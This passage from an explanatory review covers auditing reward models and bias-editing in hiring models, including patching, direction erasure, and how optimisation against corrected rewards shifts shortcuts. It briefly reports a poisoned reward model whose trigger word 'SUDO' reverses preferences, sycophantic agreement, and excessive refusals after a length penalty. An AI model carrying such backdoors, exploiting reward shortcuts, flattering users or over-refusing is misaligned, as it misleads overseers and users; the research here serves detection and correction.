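The auditor can also copy in the other direction, from the misspelt essay into the corrected one. The two tests can give different results when components duplicate each other, just as removing one of two interchangeable cues can leave a score unchanged while adding one raises it.

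The result of patching also depends on how the inputs differ. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) alters multiple-choice questions in two ways, swapping either the letter of the correct option or its content, and notes that the altered prompt essentially defines the task. If the corrected essay is also longer, patching may find the components that respond to length.

### Splitting a reward into contributions

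Patching is slow because the model has to run again for each component. Nadaf (2026) describes *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, and reports that patching all 64 components of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes per pair of answers. Calculating each component's direct contribution to the score took about 10 seconds.

This calculation is possible because each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The final activations are the starting values plus everything these parts added:

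h_final = h_start + Σ (attention_l + feedforward_l)

Since the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, it splits the same way:

r = w · h_start + Σ (w · attention_l + w · feedforward_l) + c

The sum runs over the layers l and has no remainder. In practice, models also rescale the total just before the last step, but Nadaf leaves this rescaling out of the contributions.

Nadaf calculated the contributions for about 695 preference pairs on each of two reward models, an older Skywork model and ArmoRM. ArmoRM combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used an average direction, and the contributions for that model are approximate. In both models, the last feed-forward network was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of pairs on helpfulness, safety and correctness. An auditor might conclude from this that the last layers make the decision.

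Nadaf then checked this by patching, but only on one pair per category, for a total of three pairs per model. For each pair, the library copied one component's activations at a time from the worse answer into the better one. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect.

| Category of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
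| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These numbers would be close to 1 if contributions predicted the effect of patching. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward network contributed the most (5.6 points), but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward network changed the reward by 30 points.

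We expect some disagreement between a component's contribution and the effect of editing it, because the contribution includes only what the component adds directly to the score. Suppose an early layer counts the words and a late layer turns the count into points. The early layer's direct contribution may be zero, but changing its output changes the score. The late layer's response may also be nonlinear. If it stops adding points above a certain length, the count can change above that length without changing the score.

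Redundancy can produce the opposite error, where a component contributes a lot but patching it has little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling some of a language model's attention heads makes others more important, and these partly make up for the loss. Nadaf attributes the weak effect of the late layers to this kind of compensation.

That explanation doesn't work for the last feed-forward network, because no later layer can compensate for it. Replacing its output at the final token should change the weighted sum by exactly the difference in its contribution. The more likely cause is how the library handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter answer. If the worse answer is shorter, the better answer's final token keeps its own activations, and the reward model computes the score from that token. Patching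 the last layer then doesn't change the score, while patching an early layer still affects the final token through attention.

The 30-point effect is suspicious too. Replacing everything in one answer's run with the other's would change the reward only by the difference between the two answers' rewards, which averaged 6.4 points on the helpfulness pairs. A much larger change suggests that mixing the two runs disrupted the model. Contributions are still a poor substitute for patching, for the reasons above, but six pairs tested this way are too few to estimate reliably how much the two methods usually disagree.

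### Race and gender directions in hiring models

Karvonen and Marks used affine editing in four open-weight models to address the hiring gaps that appeared when they added realistic company details. They found the race and gender directions using short made-up scenarios written by a language model, rather than the test résumés. They divided each entry of a direction by the standard deviation of that activation, then scaled the direction to length 1. In every layer, they set every token's value along both directions to the midpoint.

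Gaps in interview rates had reached 11 percentage points in these models. The edit cut them to less than 2.5 points in every case, and typically to less than 1. It also reduced the preference for historically Black colleges, even though the race direction came from a separate dataset and not from college names. This suggests that the models represented names and colleges partly along the same direction.

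The edit's side effects varied by model. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because simple erasure left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The table shows how the midpoint edit affected scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the share of candidates the models accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
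| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit probably changed how strict Gemma-3 12B was, as well as correcting bias. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that is hard to believe for this model, whose overall acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if race and gender had each created a gap of 12 points, the largest average gap in the study, raising everyone to the acceptance rate of the most favoured group would have increased the overall rate by only 12 points.

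Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that such edits can depend on the format of the prompt. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, made-up profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. Instead of one direction, they searched for a subspace, a set of many directions, that carried race. They trained it so that copying this part of the activations from applicant s to applicant t would change the decision in the same way as giving t the name of s:

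h′(t) = (part of h(t) outside the subspace) + (part of h(s) inside it)

Gemma's subspace used 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. On new pairs, copying the subspace's values gave the same decision as changing the name up to 85% of the time, in a test balanced so that guessing would give about 50%. To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races. They scored how much decisions varied, from 0 to 50, when only the race suggested by the name changed. Averaging cut Gemma's score by 58% for university admissions and 38% for hiring.

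They then tried the admissions subspace in new settings. It worked for hiring, where the bias score fell from 7.3 to 2.7. When the admissions profile was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but Gemma's acceptance rate also dropped from about 41% to 4%. That left little room for a gap, so the bias score alone would have been misleading.

When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8. Averaging all the activations at that point in the model lowered it almost as much, to 5.1, so the improvement does not show that the subspace isolated race. The results for Llama were even weaker.

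The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one edit transferred better. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and changed one direction per attribute throughout the network, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at a single layer and token. A subspace trained to reproduce decisions in one prompt format may include information about that format as well as race. Whatever the reason, an employer would have to repeat the test with its own prompt.

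### Biases that erasure removes from reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested erasure on five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. They erased directions from the final activations, just before the model calculates its score. If the model ends in a weighted sum, erasing a direction subtracts from the score an amount proportional to the probe's reading of the feature, by the formula above.

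The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer that a language model had made much longer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | After | Long correct answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
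| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Erasing length reduced DeBERTa's accuracy on long correct answers from high to roughly chance, so its success on them had come from their length. The four newer models had the opposite bias and marked long correct answers down. Erasing length removed most of this penalty in three of the four. Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models' developers had overcorrected for the old preference for long answers.

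On a wider set of answers, the same edit reduced the correlation between length and DeBERTa's reward from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised AllenAI's from 0.37 to 0.44. The edit may still have worked on AllenAI, since removing a penalty on long answers should make rewards rise more with length. Differences between the questions also confound the correlation. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues took new length directions from chat answers and compared 64 answers to each prompt. The average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

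All five models also penalised uncertainty. When "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was added to a correct answer, that answer beat an incorrect one less often, by an average of 23 percentage points. After erasure, the penalty was less than 2 points for every model, and DeBERTa slightly favoured the uncertain version. But when a model already ranked the right answer first, erasure also made it less likely to prefer a direct statement of that answer to an uncertain one. On the mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model's preference for the direct version fell from 100% to 60%.

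The edit only partly removed the effect of the correct answer's position in multiple-choice questions. DeBERTa's accuracy varied much less with position after the edit, and two other models improved somewhat, but the Llama-based Skywork model hardly changed.

Erasure failed on sycophancy, measured here as agreement with an answer the user suggests. Fein and colleagues erased a direction separating agreement from disagreement. Before the edit, the models preferred a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. On one set of tasks, the edit reduced how often the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model followed wrong suggestions, from 37% to 16%. It also reduced how often a correct suggestion led the model from the wrong answer to the right one, from 57% to 17%. On mathematics, the edit increased how often AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions,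 from 76% to 89%. A direction for agreement can't separate good agreement from bad, because the model should agree only when the user is right.

They also classify a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant to simple edits, but the evidence for this is weaker. Rewards correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model, but the average absolute correlation was only about 0.1. In a separate check, removing a single direction made it much harder for a classifier to recognise style. Its AUROC fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

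Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point after the edits for length, uncertainty and position. This result does not show whether such an edit still helps when a language model trains against the edited scores.

### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

The biases in that study had names, but an auditor may know only that a reward model changes its mind when the wording changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a preference as unstable if the model ranks two answers correctly but reverses them after an edit that preserves their meaning. The researchers altered pairs in three ways until the ranking flipped:

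- GPT-4o paraphrased the words to which the reward was most sensitive.
- A program added a warning to the better answer and a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one.
- In a reward model that had learned from poisoned training data, the trigger word "SUDO" in the prompt reversed the preference.

The trigger word is a planted shortcut, but the added phrases are less clearly shortcuts, because a reader might reasonably think less of an answer that warns it may be misleading.

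The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on four reward models and looked for features that became more active in the altered answers. They then suppressed those features:

h′ = ĥ + Σ (η − 1) zⱼ dⱼ

Here ĥ is the autoencoder's copy of the activations, zⱼ is the strength of feature j, and dⱼ is its direction. The factor η is zero or negative, so the edit removes the feature or reverses it. The table shows how many flipped preferences this edit restored on a set of harmless and harmful answers, compared with two other methods: an edit to a direction in the ordinary activations, and a correction that learns from examples how much to add to each score.

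| Reward model and alteration | Ordinary direction | Sparse features | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B, paraphrase | 8% | 30% | 21% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B, added phrases | 10% | 25% | 81% |
| Poisoned model, trigger word | 1% | 95% | 21% |

Suppressing sparse features worked best on the trigger word, and the poisoned model still ranked 96% of the unaltered pairs correctly. This is good evidence that the selected features carried the trigger's effect. The learned correction is weaker evidence about the cause. It adds a number to the score without changing how the model computes it, so it may have learned to recognise the added phrases, as a probe would.

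The sparse edit also reduced the general accuracy of one Qwen-based Skywork model, which fell from 83% to about 60% on RewardBench 2. The loss was nearly the same whichever features the researchers suppressed, probably because the formula starts from the autoencoder's imperfect copy ĥ instead of the real activations. The edit therefore changes every score, even when none of the suppressed features is active.

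### When an edit gives the wrong answer

An edit can change a score just by putting the model in an unfamiliar state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that three common methods, based on average differences, sparse autoencoders and learned subspaces, all push activations away from their natural distribution. A control edit of the same size helps to detect when this is the cause. When Nguyen and Tan removed 500 random dimensions from Gemma, it rejected every applicant. Removing the race subspace had the same result in hiring, so those rejections aren't evidence that the model relied on race.

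A direction can also represent more than its label suggests. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts and added each one to Skywork's activations. "Confidence" and "hedging" both raised the reward, although they are opposites, so the directions probably share something else, such as fluency or length. "Agreement" raised it the most, but when Nadaf tested actual texts, using only two pairs, the model strongly penalised flattering agreement with a false claim.

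If an edit leaves the score unchanged, the model may still rely on the feature, because it may get the same information another way. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and control patches of unrelated states. After Fein and colleagues removed one length direction in their smallest Skywork model, a classifier could still separate long answers from short ones with an AUROC of 0.77. An auditor who erases length can check for remaining length information by padding some answers and scoring them with the edited model. If padding still changes the scores, the model is probably getting length from somewhere else.

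## What an audit misses once outputs are optimised for the score

Erasing a direction can remove a reward model's length bias on a fixed set of answers, but developers use reward models to train language models and to select new answers. Optimising for the score changes which answers the reward model evaluates, so a correction that worked in the audit can fail, and a feature that had little effect there can start to matter.

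### How optimisation changes the inputs

Best-of-N selection can make rare answers common. Suppose one answer in 100 contains an odd phrase, which the reward model overrates so much that any answer with the phrase outscores every answer without it. An auditor who samples ordinary answers sees the phrase in about 1% of them. If a developer generates 64 answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the phrase appears in 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%, of the answers kept.

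Training can change the answers even more. Developers usually train a language model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from its starting version. With perfect training, the result would be:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and an answer scores two points higher than its rival, training makes it about 55 (e⁴) times more likely relative to that rival than it was before.

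A model's score can correlate weakly with a feature during an audit but strongly once outputs are optimised for that score. Park and colleagues found this in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model's probabilities imply a reward for every answer. According to Lamparth and colleagues, that reward correlated only weakly with length on data like the training pairs, but substantially on answers the trained model wrote itself.

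LLM judges can also become less reliable as the model they score is trained. In a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak LLM judge checked a language model's answers against a rubric, and the model trained on those verdicts. A panel of stronger judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge newly counted as met, from 39% to 65% over the course of training.

### A correction that passes its own audit

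Many developers respond to a known bias by correcting the reward for that one feature. To study such corrections, Lamparth and colleagues regress the score on several features over the audit distribution and use the coefficients as their measure of linear reliance. If the coefficient for length is g₁, the simplest correction for length is:

corrected score = score − g₁ × length

A reward with the length term subtracted is guaranteed to pass the same audit. The original regression left a residual that is uncorrelated with every measured feature in the audit data, and the subtraction changes neither that residual nor the other terms. Repeating the regression on the same answers must therefore give length a coefficient of exactly zero and leave the other coefficients unchanged, which confirms only that the developer subtracted the term correctly.

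An invented example shows how the coefficient can reappear. A reward model gives 4 points to answers that are both long and confident, and 0 to all others. The audit set contains equal numbers of four kinds of answer: long or short, and confident or not. Long answers average 2 points and short ones average 0, so g₁ is 2 and the correction subtracts 2 points from every long answer. The last two columns show which answers are selected if a developer generates four at random from the same mix and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

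| Answer | Original score | Corrected score | Share of winners, original | Share of winners, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hesitant | 0 | 0 | 10.5% | 15.6% |
| Long, hesitant | 0 | −2 | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Short, confident | 0 | 0 | 10.5% | 15.6% |
| Long, confident | 4 | 2 | 68.4% | 68.4% |

On the audit set, long and short answers now both average 0, so the length coefficient is zero. But length adds two points to confident answers and subtracts two from hesitant ones, and these effects cancel out. Most of the winners are confident, so a regression on the winners gives length a coefficient of about 1.9.

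The correction reduces the share of long answers among the winners from 79% to 69%. But the share of confident answers rises from 79% to 84%, because long, hesitant answers now rarely win. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where correcting for one feature shifts another shortcut in this way without improving quality.

The coefficient changes in this example because length and confidence interact. If the reward were a plain weighted sum of the features, its coefficients would be the same on every set of answers, but substitution could still happen through correlations in the language model's own writing. For normally distributed features measured in standard deviations, removing a reward of *a* points for length changes average confidence by:

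change in confidence = −ρ × a / β

Here ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. If ρ = −0.3 (longer answers tend to be less confident), *a* = 1 and β = 0.5, confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations, because the correction removes the old reward for length, which had encouraged long, hedged answers.

### A length penalty in a real training run

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The reward was the score from the 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They used four random seeds for each penalty, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps each.

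To measure confidence, they asked each trained model 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which call for short factual answers, and had it output a probability that its answer was right. They also tested each model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The table shows averages over the four seeds.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat answers, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
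| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. At the strongest penalty, the changes in length, accuracy, confidence and AUROC were all statistically significant, while at the middle strength most were too small to be sure of. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction successful.

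Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected the training towards confidence. This is plausible, because hedging takes extra words and this reward model gives uncertain answers lower scores, as Fein and colleagues found. But most of the harm was lost accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence.

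The experiment also measured confidence on trivia questions, not in the chat answers that the reward model scored during training. It didn't check whether the reward model's response to confidence had changed. A strong penalty might simply have damaged the language model, and a penalty of similar size on a harmless feature would help test this. The accuracy estimate at the strongest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

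The side effect may depend on the models involved. When Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three other language models with a different reward model, the remaining problem was excessive refusals. They showed this with examples but didn't measure it against training without the penalty. In the Skywork experiment, sycophancy didn't change significantly. When a user objected, the model abandoned 58% of its correct answers without a penalty and 60% with the strongest one.

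### Published length corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on the five reward models from the erasure experiments. The first was the erasure method of Fein and colleagues. The second, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores.

A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the highest-scoring one with and without the corrections. Over all answers to AlpacaEval, a collection of general chat prompts, calibration cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, so the audit looked successful.

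Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the table shows the average correlation within each set of 64 answers. The length-adjusted win rates show how often an LLM judge preferred the answer picked with the correction to the one picked without it.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After erasure | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
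| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and in three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, the same calibration left all five models favouring longer answers, and the accuracy of the AllenAI model's winning answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

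A correlation between length and reward over all prompts can be misleading because some prompts call for longer answers than others. If those prompts also tend to receive higher rewards, subtracting the overall length curve overcorrects when comparing answers to the same prompt. Erasure probably did better because Fein and colleagues estimate their direction from long and short answers to the same prompt.

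Much of calibration's failure therefore comes from auditing the wrong comparisons. An auditor could have found that part of the failure in the 64 candidates without selecting any winners. The AllenAI result for erasure is harder to explain this way, because the correlation within prompts fell almost to zero, yet the win rate was the lowest in the table. Nobody measured other features of the chosen answers, so erasure may have shifted selection to another shortcut or removed something useful.

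Calibration changed the win rate by at most 1.8 points in either direction, and the win rate itself responds somewhat to length. This comparison used the calibration's default setting without tuning. Three people worked on both the comparison and the erasure paper. Huang and colleagues got better results when they trained language models on calibrated rewards, with length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with uncalibrated rewards.

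### Thirty papers on correcting rewards

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. Most concern length, but some deal with sycophancy or several shortcuts at once. None reported enough evidence to show that a correction had improved quality without shifting another shortcut.

- In 5 papers, quality fell in at least one setting. Two of these cases come from the best-of-64 tests above.
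- In 12, quality improved on optimised outputs, but the researchers didn't measure a stated list of other shortcuts.
- In 13, the results don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of optimised outputs.

Some results in the group of 12 are encouraging. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) reports that its corrected reward model led to shorter answers and higher length-adjusted win rates in both direct preference optimisation and best-of-N selection. Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on their length-edited pairs and used it to train a language model. The language model gave shorter answers than one trained with the uncorrected reward, and its length-adjusted win rate was 37%, compared with 19%.

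These corrections may well have worked, but without the missing measurements, readers can't rule out a side effect like the one in the Skywork experiment. No paper in the review measured confidence in optimised outputs.

### Why a better fixed test set isn't enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that adding more questions to the audit can't solve the problem in general. They construct four cases with the same audit answers, reward model, correction and true quality scores, so every possible audit statistic is identical. The cases differ only in the starting language model, yet training leads to four different outcomes.

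In the proof, true quality is one feature, and the reward adds length and confidence to it with equal weight. The correction removes length, and the result depends on how length correlates with quality and confidence in the starting model's answers. The table shows the changes in standard deviations when β is 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
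|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the two middle cases, so confidence falls there. The paper's definition of substitution counts any change in another shortcut, even a fall, which seems too broad for that name. The table uses −0.5 instead, and the proof works equally well.

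The theorem assumes that scores and features stay within fixed limits on the starting model's answers, and that training reaches the ideal result given by the e^(r/β) formula. It also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting model. If they did, an auditor who knows β could weight each answer by e^(r/β) and estimate what training would produce.

That estimate fails when training favours answers that the starting model almost never writes. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers scores 5 points above all the others. An audit of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no such answer, but these answers would make up about 69% of the trained model's output with β at 0.5.

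A correction that looks perfect in one audit may be wrong in another. Suppose a reward rises with length up to 300 words and then falls. A developer who audited short answers would subtract points for length, while one who audited long answers would add them. In a simulation with a similar curved reward, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average length of the audit answers, and the outcome switched from harmful substitution to success with a side effect.

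Accuracy on answer pairs also misses changes in scale. If a correction halves every score, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the trained model changes as though the developer had doubled β. Reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction would reveal the change in scale.

The theorem shows only that audits can't settle every case, so they may still be useful in practice. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models and compared their accuracy on a standard test with the results of optimising for them. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for training. Zang and colleagues' audit also predicted how training turned out.

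### Testing the optimised outputs

An auditor can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring the optimised outputs. The auditor optimises one copy of the language model for the original reward and another for the corrected one, then compares the average quality of their answers and the average level of each of the other shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this gives the right classification, but the proof is short because they define the outcomes by these same averages.

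Getting the measurements is harder. The auditor needs a measure of quality that doesn't make the same errors as the reward model. An answer key works for trivia, but most chat questions don't have one. The auditor also has to list the shortcuts in advance. Lamparth and colleagues suggest including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and they say a clean result shows only that the correction didn't shift the features on the list.

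Best-of-N selection takes less compute than training against the reward model. With 512 prompts and 64 answers per prompt, the language model must generate 32,768 answers, but the auditor can reuse them for every reward model and correction. However, selection can't produce answers that the starting model never generates, so it may miss problems that training would create.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting models. Testing two models with two rewards, and four seeds per combination, takes 16 training runs. If quality falls, the auditor can repeat the training with weaker versions of the correction, though each strength needs further runs. If a weaker version improves quality, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed useful information. The Skywork experiment used a language model with only 3 billion parameters, so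 the same tests on a leading model would need far more compute.

### Applicants and students who adapt

Hiring screens and graders could have the same problem if people learn what scores well. For example, an audit that used only résumés from before AI writing tools became common would have missed the preference Xu and colleagues found for résumés written by the same model that screens them.

That study simulated hiring, so it doesn't show how real applicants adapt. They would probably adapt more slowly than a language model in training, because the model receives a score for every answer it writes, while an applicant may learn only whether an employer called back. Students with access to scored practice tests, like the ones Perelman's team used on e-rater, get more feedback than applicants.
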